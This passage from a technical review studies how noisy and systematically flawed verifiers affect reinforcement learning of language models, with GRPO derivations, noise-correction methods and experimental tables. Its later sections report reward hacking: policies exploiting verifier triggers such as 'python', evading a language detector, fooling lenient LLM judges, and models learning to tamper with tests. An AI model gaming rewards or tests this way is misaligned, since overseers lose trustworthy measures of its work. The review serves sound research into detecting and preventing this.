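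The equation simplifies in two ways. First, it treats all wrong answers as one kind and all right answers as another. Rad and colleagues worked out the case with many kinds of each and found that the additional kinds change the speed of learning but not its direction. Second, it treats every problem separately, whereas a network applies what it learns on one problem to others.

### How a delay becomes a loss

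A verifier with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.3 has a J of 0.6. When half of the attempts are wrong, its noisy rewards average 0.4 and have a standard deviation of 0.49. The advantage gap is 0.6/0.49 = 1.22, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier, so learning is 61% as fast.

The slowdown gets worse as the policy improves. Once *p* is small, the equation simplifies to

$$p \approx \frac{4}{\eta^2 t^2}\ \text{(clean)}, \qquad p \approx \frac{s(0)}{\eta J\,t}\ \text{(noisy, FNR above zero)}$$

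With η = 1, these formulas give 20 time units to reach *p* = 0.01 with clean feedback and 76 with noisy feedback. The table shows the times from the full equation, starting at *p* = 0.5.

| Target share of wrong answers | Clean | Noisy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 19.7 | 84 | 4.3 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 776 | 12 |

The clean run speeds up at the end because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When nearly every attempt is right, clean rewards are nearly all 1, so their standard deviation is close to zero and the rare failures get very large negative advantages. With an FNR of 0.3, the verifier rejects right answers at random, so the standard deviation never falls much below 0.46 and the rare failures don't get such large negative advantages.

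When training time is fixed, this delay leaves the noisy run with a worse policy. If both runs stop after 20 time units, the clean policy is wrong about 1% of the time and the noisy one about 5%. Rad and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a run with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a clean one. That is roughly right early in training, but it underestimates the steps needed near the end if the verifier makes false negatives.

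### False positives and false negatives

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, with five runs per setting and no KL penalty. The model solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training. The last column of the table gives the equation's predicted speed for a problem with that success rate, as a percentage of the clean speed.

| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training | Predicted initial speed |
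|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | 23% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | 0% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −7% |

Accuracy changed in the direction given by the sign of J throughout. However, at J = −0.1 the equation predicts only a slow decline, and accuracy fell almost to zero, possibly because the failing models wrote longer answers. The training software gave no reward to answers over the length limit, and Rad and colleagues note that this adds false negatives and lowers J further.

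The two runs with J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine the speed. Rad and colleagues attribute the difference to the late-time formulas, but under those formulas learning is faster with false positives than with false negatives. With J = 0.6, going from *p* = 0.5 to *p* = 0.01 takes about 26 time units if all the errors are false positives and about 89 if they are all false negatives. The speed at the start of training fits the result better, since these models still failed most problems.

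The equation implies a crossover at *p* = 0.5. While most attempts are wrong, false negatives do less harm than false positives at the same J, because they keep rewards rare, which gives each success a large advantage. Once most attempts are right, false positives do less harm. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and found that false negatives reduced accuracy faster than false positives did. This fits the equation if the models solved most of the problems for much of the training, but neither experiment tested the crossover directly.

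*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also varied the two error rates separately, but its method can't show which error is worse. For each group, it decided at random whether to turn all passes into fails and, independently, whether to turn all fails into passes. If only one of these happens, every reward in the group is the same and the group has no effect. If both happen, the advantages reverse. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of any outcome.

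### How much noise training can tolerate

In several experiments, training worked well even when many rewards were wrong. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped 40% of the rewards for mathematics problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, every attempt at an affected question received the wrong reward. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards.

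The table compares four studies by the share of the clean run's improvement that the noisy run achieved.

| Study | Model | Unit flipped | J | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Question | 0.2 | 95% |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Qwen3-8B | Group | 0.4 | 95% |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Qwen3-8B | Group | 0.2 | 79% |
| Hou | OLMo-2 1B | Attempt | 0.8 | 91% and 106% |
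| Hou | OLMo-2 1B | Attempt | 0.4 | 61% and 83% |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Attempt | 0.7 | 73% |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Attempt | 0.3 | 23% or 40% |

Hou's figures are for two separate seeds, and those for J = 0.4 come from an earlier point in training and a different set of problems. The two figures for Rad and colleagues at J = 0.3 are for false positives and false negatives.

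*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) reports much larger losses in some models. With an FPR of 0.4 and an FNR of 0.5, Llama-3.2-1B scored 35.0% on GSM8K, 30.7 points below the clean run. With J = 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points on the MATH benchmark but Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2, so J alone can't predict the loss.

Hou attributes the small loss at 10% flips partly to GRPO's normalisation. Flips shrink the expected difference between rewards for right and wrong answers, and Hou argues that dividing by the standard deviation restores it. But flips also add variance, so the division doesn't fully compensate. At a success rate of 20%, flipping 10% of rewards reduces the advantage gap to 73% of its clean value, which is lower than the J of 0.8. Hou's more convincing explanation is that the optimiser, Adam, divides each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients,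 so a uniformly weaker signal doesn't necessarily mean smaller steps.

Training also averages over many verdicts, which makes it more tolerant of noise than some other uses of a verifier. Hou used the same noisy verifiers to pick the best of 32 answers from the untrained model. A perfect verifier raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, accuracy rose to 53.1%, which was 57% of the improvement with a perfect verifier. With 30% flipped, it rose to 28.7%, or 14% of that improvement. Choosing one answer depends on the few verdicts at the top of the ranking, so a single false positive among them can decide the result.

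### Flipping whole groups or single attempts

Noise does less damage if it affects a whole group at once. Suppose a verifier reverses every reward in a group with probability *e*. Each reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the group mean becomes 1 minus the old mean, so every difference from the mean changes sign. The standard deviation stays the same. The new advantages *A*′ are therefore *A* with probability 1 − *e* and −*A* with probability *e*, and their average is

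$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-e)A + e(-A) = (1-2e)A$$

In the earlier group of four with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73. Flipping the rewards in 10% of groups lowers its average advantage to +1.38. If the flip rate is below 50% and clipping has no effect, the average update has the same direction as it would without noise.

Flipping the reward for each attempt separately gives almost the same average for this group, +1.35. The difference matters in groups whose attempts are all right or all wrong. Reversing all the rewards in such a group leaves them equal, so the group still has no effect. But if the verifier flips the reward for each of 16 wrong attempts with probability 10%, there is an 81% chance that at least one gets a reward, and the update then reinforces a wrong answer. Groups with equal rewards are common, so flipping attempts separately adds many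 updates that contain only noise.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compared four kinds of noise on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. The table shows the final validation reward when each unit had a 10% chance of being flipped.

| What flips together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
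| All results in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All of one attempt's results | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One result | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Both kinds of group noise did better than both kinds of attempt noise. However, the last three rows come from two seeds for Qwen and one for GLM, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

The study repeated the whole-group flips with three to six seeds per setting. The next table shows Qwen3-8B's average reward at two fixed points late in training, not its peak.

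| Groups flipped | Average reward | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The intervals include a loss of about 3 points even at 10% and 20% noise, so the results don't prove that such noise is harmless. The intervals also reflect only variation between training runs on the same 90 validation problems, not variation across other problems.

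In a smaller set of runs with 40% noise, the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89.4%. The policy trained with noisy rewards could still find the solutions but produced them less reliably.

The noise in this study also never affected the format penalty, which took 0.25 points from any answer without a proper code block. Many early answers ran out of space before they reached the code, so the models could improve their scores by learning to finish, regardless of noise in the test results. A verifier that also made random errors about format might have done more damage.

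### Why the losses differ

The training budget explains part of the disagreement. Rad and colleagues went through their training problems twice. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* drew 48 problems per step from a set of 374, so after 260 steps each problem had come up about 33 times, with new random flips each time. At a flip rate of 30%, a problem's rewards would on average have been reversed 10 of those times and left intact the other 23. The clean runs had also levelled off by then, which gave slower runs time to catch up.

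*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* increased the number of attempts per problem (the group size), but the gap between noisy and clean runs remained and the returns diminished sharply. This seems to contradict Rad and colleagues, who expected more attempts or more updates to speed up learning. Their equation doesn't include group size, though, and larger groups reduce random variation around the policy's average path without moving the policy along it faster. Training the noisy runs until they stopped improving would better test whether they catch up with the clean ones. Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 updates and leave that question open.

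A KL penalty can prevent the noisy run from ever matching the clean one. With the penalty, *p* stops changing where the pull towards the reference policy balances the push from the reward, and noise weakens only the push. Suppose the reference policy is wrong half the time, the learning rate is 1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.05. In Rad and colleagues' extended equation, the share of wrong answers then settles at about 3% with clean rewards and 10% with the noisy verifier from the worked example. El Mansouri and colleagues proved a similar result for their version of GRPO. With a fixed KL penalty, the policy trained on noisy rewards ends up better than the reference but always worse than the policy trained on clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments included such a penalty, while those of Rad and colleagues and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* did not.

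El Mansouri and colleagues' main experiments also left out clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points. Even with correct rewards, Hou's runs without clipping scored 3.5 to 6.3 points lower than the reference run when trained on attempts from older versions of the policy. Some of the large losses may therefore come from unstable training that noise made worse. El Mansouri and colleagues found that clipping stabilised the updates but didn't remove the need to correct for noise.

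The choice of model also matters, but not consistently. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flips, whereas Qwen2.5-7B tolerated 40%. In El Mansouri and colleagues' tests on MATH, a Llama model was the more robust one. Llama-3.1-8B may also be unstable for reasons other than noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, its reward with clean feedback fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training, compared with a fall from 0.651 to 0.542 with 10% group flips.

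### Correcting the gradient

The loss corrections from supervised learning also work for rewards. In the backward correction, the trainer replaces the observed reward *r* with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the verifier with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.3, a reward of 1 becomes 1.5 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.17. Correct attempts then average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and incorrect ones average 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0. These are the same averages that a perfect verifier would give.

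Standard GRPO cancels this correction because subtracting the mean removes any constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes any scaling. El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this either by using Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or by dividing by an estimate of the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had. For the example verifier at *p* = 0.5, the noisy rewards have a variance of 0.24, of which 0.15 comes from the errors. Subtracting the 0.15 and dividing by J² gives 0.25, the variance of clean rewards. In a small group, the variance estimate can be negative, so the method sets a minimum.

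The table shows some of the results with Dr. GRPO and simulated flips, as percentage accuracy.

| Model and task | FPR, FNR | Clean | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
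| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

The correction helped in every case but usually recovered less than half of the loss. In one case, the corrected run beat the clean run by 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regulariser, though the difference could be due to chance.

In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes the FPR from the correction formula, so the correction only divides every advantage by J. This is equivalent to multiplying the KL penalty by J and dividing the learning rate by J. For the example verifier, a trainer could get the same result from uncorrected rewards by reducing the KL penalty by 40% and raising the learning rate by two thirds.

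El Mansouri and colleagues also tested the method on existing reward models, whose errors they hadn't introduced themselves. They set aside 20% of the training data, changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and measured how often the reward model misjudged each kind. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. With this reward model, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain in these tests. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

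Some of these gains may be due to chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the reward correction with GRPO without the adjusted standard deviation. By their argument, this should leave the advantages unchanged, but accuracy was 3.7 points lower than without the correction in one test and 0.8 points higher in another. These differences probably reflect variation between runs, and several of the reported gains are smaller than 3.7 points.

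Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed both a backward correction and a forward one that needs only the FNR. For example, the forward correction can give each rewarded attempt a weight of FNR and each unrewarded attempt a weight of −(1 − FNR). With an FNR of 0.3, right attempts then average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, whatever the FPR. With an FPR of 0.1, wrong attempts average 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, which is −J. Making wrong attempts less probable necessarily makes right ones more probable, so the update points in the clean direction on average. The weights also stay small when J is close to zero, whereas the backward correction then divides by a tiny number. Cai and colleagues found that the forward version learned faster and was more stable under heavy noise.

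The false negative rate is easier to estimate during training than both error rates together. Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of the rejections was enough. When the simulated false negatives depended on the format of the answer, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

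Both methods assume that errors are random. El Mansouri and colleagues also use one pair of error rates throughout training, although the policy's answers change and its own mistakes may be harder to detect than altered numbers. Errors that follow a pattern can break these assumptions.

### Forecasting events that happen once

Some noise would remain even with a perfect record of what happened. If an event has a 70% chance of occurring, predicting that it will occur is the better forecast but will be wrong 30% of the time. Rewarding yes-or-no forecasts of this event by its outcome is therefore equivalent to using a verifier with an FPR and an FNR of 30%, which has a J of 0.4.

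All forecasts of the same event share one outcome, so an unlikely outcome reverses the rewards for the whole group. The average advantage is 0.4*A*, as with group flips at a rate of 30%. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the flips changed each time a problem came up again, but an event happens only once. Training on it repeatedly reuses the same outcome, which the model may memorise. The trainer needs more events to average out the noise.

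A trainer can also ask for a probability and score it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast *f* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is π, the average score is

$$(f-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi)$$

The second term is the unavoidable noise. It doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best forecast is still the true probability.

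Single outcomes can be misleading, however. When the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 90% has a worse average score than a forecast of 70% (0.25 compared with 0.21). But the 90% forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent events of this kind.

GRPO's normalisation can turn this noise into a bias. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, half of the forecasts in a group are 70% and the other half are 90%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The 90% forecasts get an advantage of +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Their average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training makes the policy overconfident. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equal in size, although overconfident forecasts lose much more reward when they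 are wrong than they gain when they are right. Without the division, the average advantage is −0.02, which is small but has the correct sign.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to predict which of two research ideas would turn out better. The reward depended only on the final choice and the format of the answer. As training approached 24,000 steps, the answers became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. The answers then shrank to nine tokens, which stated the choice in the required format without any reasoning, and the reward returned to about its previous level. Noise in the outcomes may have contributed by rewarding good reasoning less reliably, but a reward for the choice alone wouldn't have preserved the reasoning even if every outcome had been certain.

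## What happens when the errors follow a pattern the learner can find?

Random errors average out over many attempts, but errors with a pattern may not. If feedback wrongly rewards the same behavior on every task, a reinforcement learner can adopt that behavior, and its true performance may stall or collapse even if such errors were rare at the start. Errors that differ from task to task give the learner no single behavior to adopt. In two experiments with such errors, performance fell by between almost nothing and about 12 percentage points.

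### Corrupted reward channels

In a boat-racing game, a reinforcement learner found that it could score highly by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, although it lost every race. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat this as one case of a general problem. Each state *s* has a true reward Ṙ(*s*), but the agent observes

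$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

where the corruption function *C*ₛ may differ from state to state. In most of the race, it leaves the reward unchanged. In the lagoon, it turns a reward of zero into a high one.

If a sensor misreads rewards at random, an agent can reduce the error by visiting a state many times and averaging the readings. Averaging does not help when a corrupted state gives the same false reading on every visit, and further visits only make the agent more confident in that reading. Even a few corrupted states can mislead an agent that seeks the highest observed reward, because it will head for the state whose reward is most overstated. One such state in a thousand barely changes the average error, but the agent can end up spending all its time there.

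Everitt and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupted tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Up to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. After a million steps, even with four goal tiles, it observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true average reward of only 0.01.

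An agent can know that some observed rewards are false and still choose the worst state. Suppose 100 states have observed rewards ranging from 0.01 to 1, and the agent knows that at most two are wrong. It will reasonably settle in the state with an observed reward of 1. But it would observe the same rewards if the true values of the highest and lowest states were swapped. In that worst case, the agent loses 0.99 per step, and nothing it observes will reveal the mistake.

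The agent is stuck because it learns about each state's reward only from that state. Everitt and colleagues prove that reports from other states can solve this problem. If at most *q* states give false reports, the agent can learn a state's true reward when a trusted state reports on it, or when more than 2*q* states do, since the correct reports outnumber the false ones. A supervisor who evaluates the agent's behaviour back in the lab could supply a trusted report.

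Without outside evidence, the agent can limit the damage by choosing at random among all states above a reward threshold, a method called quantilisation. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the average loss is at most 0.06 per step. On the grid with four goal tiles, quantilisation earned a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one goal tile, it earned only 0.05 to 0.38, because good states no longer outnumbered the corrupted one.

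### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested whether language models find such errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on the arithmetic problems from the running example for 500 updates, with 64 new problems per update. A program checked every answer correctly, and the researchers then changed some of its verdicts according to a fixed rule. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts on 500 new problems.

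| Change to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
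| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 updates when half of its right answers were rejected. Rejecting a common format lowered the score by less than one point, because the policy could learn to avoid that format. Policies even learned to get answers past a verifier that rejected everything in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector fail. But if a verifier rejects every answer in one subject, the policy can't avoid the error and can't learn that subject from the reward.

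Systematic false positives did far more harm. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 updates. Almost every attempt then received the same reward, so the policy's true performance stopped improving.

Performance plateaued when the rewarded word was "Certainly" and collapsed when it was "python". With "Certainly", Qwen put the word at the start and then mostly solved the sum as usual. It still found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 90.0% of problems, compared with 91.0% after clean training. With "python", it wrote something that looked like Python code and made up the output. For example, it gave −33.0534 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Rewarding the word had reinforced a whole way of answering, which replaced the arithmetic. The same outcomes appeared across three seeds, with two other training algorithms,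 and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

Egashira and colleagues then replaced the flawed verifier with the correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct verifier once every 10 updates was enough to turn the plateaus into something close to a delay. With "python", that schedule only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the correct verifier on every second update to prevent it.

In most cases the trigger persisted. The policies learned to combine it with correct answers, so the flawed verifier rewarded nearly every attempt and had little further effect. The remaining learning came from the updates with the trusted grader. Using an expensive grader only occasionally can therefore save up to 90% of its cost if training would otherwise plateau, but only half if training would otherwise collapse, and a trainer may not know in advance which to expect.

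### Predicting the outcome

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with a measure called conditional advantage. It is the average advantage of the attempts that contain the trigger *t*, calculated from correct verdicts:

$$\text{CA}(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

where *S*ₜ is the set of those attempts. In the earlier group of four, the right attempt had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the trigger appears in the right attempt and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +0.58. If it appears only in two wrong attempts, it is −0.58.

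To test this measure, the researchers trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time rewarding any answer that contained a specific three-word phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's attempts before training. The table shows four of the phrases and the share of attempts that were correct after training.

| Rewarded phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share right |
|---|---|---|---|
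| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that accompanied right answers became more common as those answers did, and led to a plateau. Phrases that accompanied wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start. With "reason step by", the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. If such phrases were rare at the start, they tended to die out, because the model learned to do the sums first.

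The initial error rate would not have predicted these results. The phrases "To the result" and "reason step by" each appeared in about one attempt in eight, so the two verifiers started with similar false-positive rates and a Youden's J close to 0.9. But one run ended with 68% of answers right and the other with 2%. A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did much less damage than either.

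In another test, a verifier that accepted approximate answers on only one side of the correct answer, such as overestimates, did worse than one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start, but it appears to have pushed all the answers in one direction.

The outcome also depends on the policy. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding that word had no effect. But accepting approximate answers made this model collapse at almost every tolerance, while the base models plateaued. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already produce nearly correct answers, so the reward provided little signal for improvement.

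A trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, neither base model fully collapsed, and Qwen's score fell at first but began to recover after about 100 updates. At 50%, training went almost as well as with a correct verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses correct verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A more likely reason is that right answers always earned the full reward, so a policy that could produce them would earn more on average than by using the trigger.

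These predictors are hard to use in practice because a trainer would need to know the trigger and have correct verdicts for a sample of attempts. Anyone who knew the trigger could usually fix the verifier instead. The evidence for the predictors also comes from only one model and one kind of task.

However, the starting frequency can rise by accident. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 1.2% of the solutions used for supervised training cheated by tampering with the tests. Of six models trained on this data, two began to cheat within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. When the cheating solutions were removed before training, two of eight models still learned to cheat, but their true reward plateaued. Removing those solutions therefore prevented models from inheriting the behaviour, but not from learning it during reinforcement learning.

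### Errors without a common trigger

Weak unit tests cause systematic false positives because they accept the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks. Half of the runs used the original tests, about three per task, and half used about 105 additional tests per task instead. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On 292 new tasks, scored with the additional tests, the policies trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the others, with a 90% interval from 0.74 lower to 0.42 higher.

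The policies didn't learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share didn't grow in 800-update runs with two other models either, though a modest rise in one of them could have gone undetected. Zhang found that the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. Each weak test accepts a different mistake, so there was no single trick to learn. When a right and a wrong program for the same task both pass, they also get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one.

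Zhang shows that it takes little compute to find the weak tests before training, by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counting how many pass the original tests but fail the additional ones. This count correlated at 0.80 with the share of false rewards during training. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of those rewards. Some repairs would have to be to the additional tests, since only 48% of the apparent false positives were wrong programs. At this scale, though, better tests would mainly make the training reward more accurate, since they barely improved the policy's ability. Larger models or longer training might give a different result.

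Wrong answer keys did more damage. Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained only on wrong answers came within 5 points of one trained on right answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those wrong answers, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated and a checker had marked wrong, and found that at least 16.4% were right. In some cases the key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

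Zhu and Kang removed the problems with right answers and trained the model on the remaining 12,769, all of which had wrong answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on a correct key, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for any answer in the required format, right or wrong. The average drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers did worse than the untrained model.

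A policy can partly exploit these errors, although Gupta and Joshi classify them as ones it can't. The average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct one, because the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes and it could easily repeat them. But it couldn't use one problem's mistake to earn a reward on the next.

Weak tests also differ from wrong answer keys in that they usually still reward right programs, so J stays positive on most tasks. A wrong key rejects every right answer to a problem and rewards a wrong one, so J is negative on that problem. This may explain much of the difference between the losses of 0.20 and 9 points, although the models and tasks differed too.

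Algorithms designed for noisy rewards didn't recover the lost performance. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to GRPO with half of the answers in the key wrong, and none came within 3 points of GRPO trained with a correct key. One of the five, Cai and colleagues' forward correction, was given the true error rate, but it assumes that errors are random.

Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had one person correct each example and another verify the correction. This process changed 372 of the examples. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples. The mistakes were ordinary human errors, so wrong labels can hurt training even when they aren't artificial.

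### Language models as judges

A language model that acts as a judge can have weaknesses that a learner can exploit on many tasks. Judges tend to be too lenient. Some accept answers with no content, and larger judges aren't reliably safer. Gupta and Joshi report that a Llama-3-70B judge approved answers consisting only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in about 81% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in about 15%.

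Policies find these weaknesses without help. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 94% of a policy's outputs turned into such a phrase. In another, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. One comparison suggests that judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict may be easier to fool than models that only output a score.

A more accurate verifier can help, but accuracy on a fixed test only roughly predicts how well a verifier trains a policy. In one set of experiments, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than before training, and those with 92% or more improved it. Yet an answer checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one raised the policy's score by only 0.8 points. It takes less compute to have a small model recheck only the answers that the rules reject, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6%. Rechecking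 corrects false negatives but can introduce false positives. Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes; in one test, nine judges were only about as useful as two independent ones.

Researchers can also train a judge to reject the tricks they have found. In experiments across two datasets, this reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that occurred without it. But a new search still found inputs that the improved judges accepted in 9% to 31% of cases. The experiments covered only one policy-judge pair, and a stronger policy might find those inputs by itself.

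### Why verifiers get worse during training

Training can raise a verifier's false-positive rate simply by removing the mistakes that the verifier catches. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and any wrong answer that contains a certain trigger. The table shows what happens if training makes right answers and wrong answers with the trigger more common by the same factor, until wrong answers without the trigger are gone.

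| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 83.3% |
| Wrong, with the trigger | 4% | 16.7% |
| Wrong, without the trigger | 76% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 100% |
| Share of rewards that go to wrong answers | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The verifier hasn't changed, but its false-positive rate has risen from 5% to 100%, and J has fallen from 0.95 to 0. The policy has also improved a lot, so a rising error rate doesn't prove that it has learned to exploit the verifier. The share in the last row is more informative. It hardly changed in Zhang's experiment, which is consistent with this account. If the trigger is easier to produce than a right answer, as "python" was, the share grows and may reach 100%.

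Better policies may also make mistakes that are harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges without an answer key rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. That study involved no training. For verifiers with an answer key, Gupta and Joshi consider it a hypothesis that error rates grow as the policy improves, because researchers have rarely measured those rates on a policy's own attempts throughout a training run.

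The problem is older than RLVR. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied it in reward models that learn from preferences. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the humans and defined the true reward. Smaller reward models learned from its choices between pairs of answers and then served as the proxy reward for a language model.

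At first, the true reward rose together with the proxy reward. Later it fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the policy's distance *d* from its starting point as the square root of the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two policies give to their outputs. The true reward, counted from zero at the start, closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

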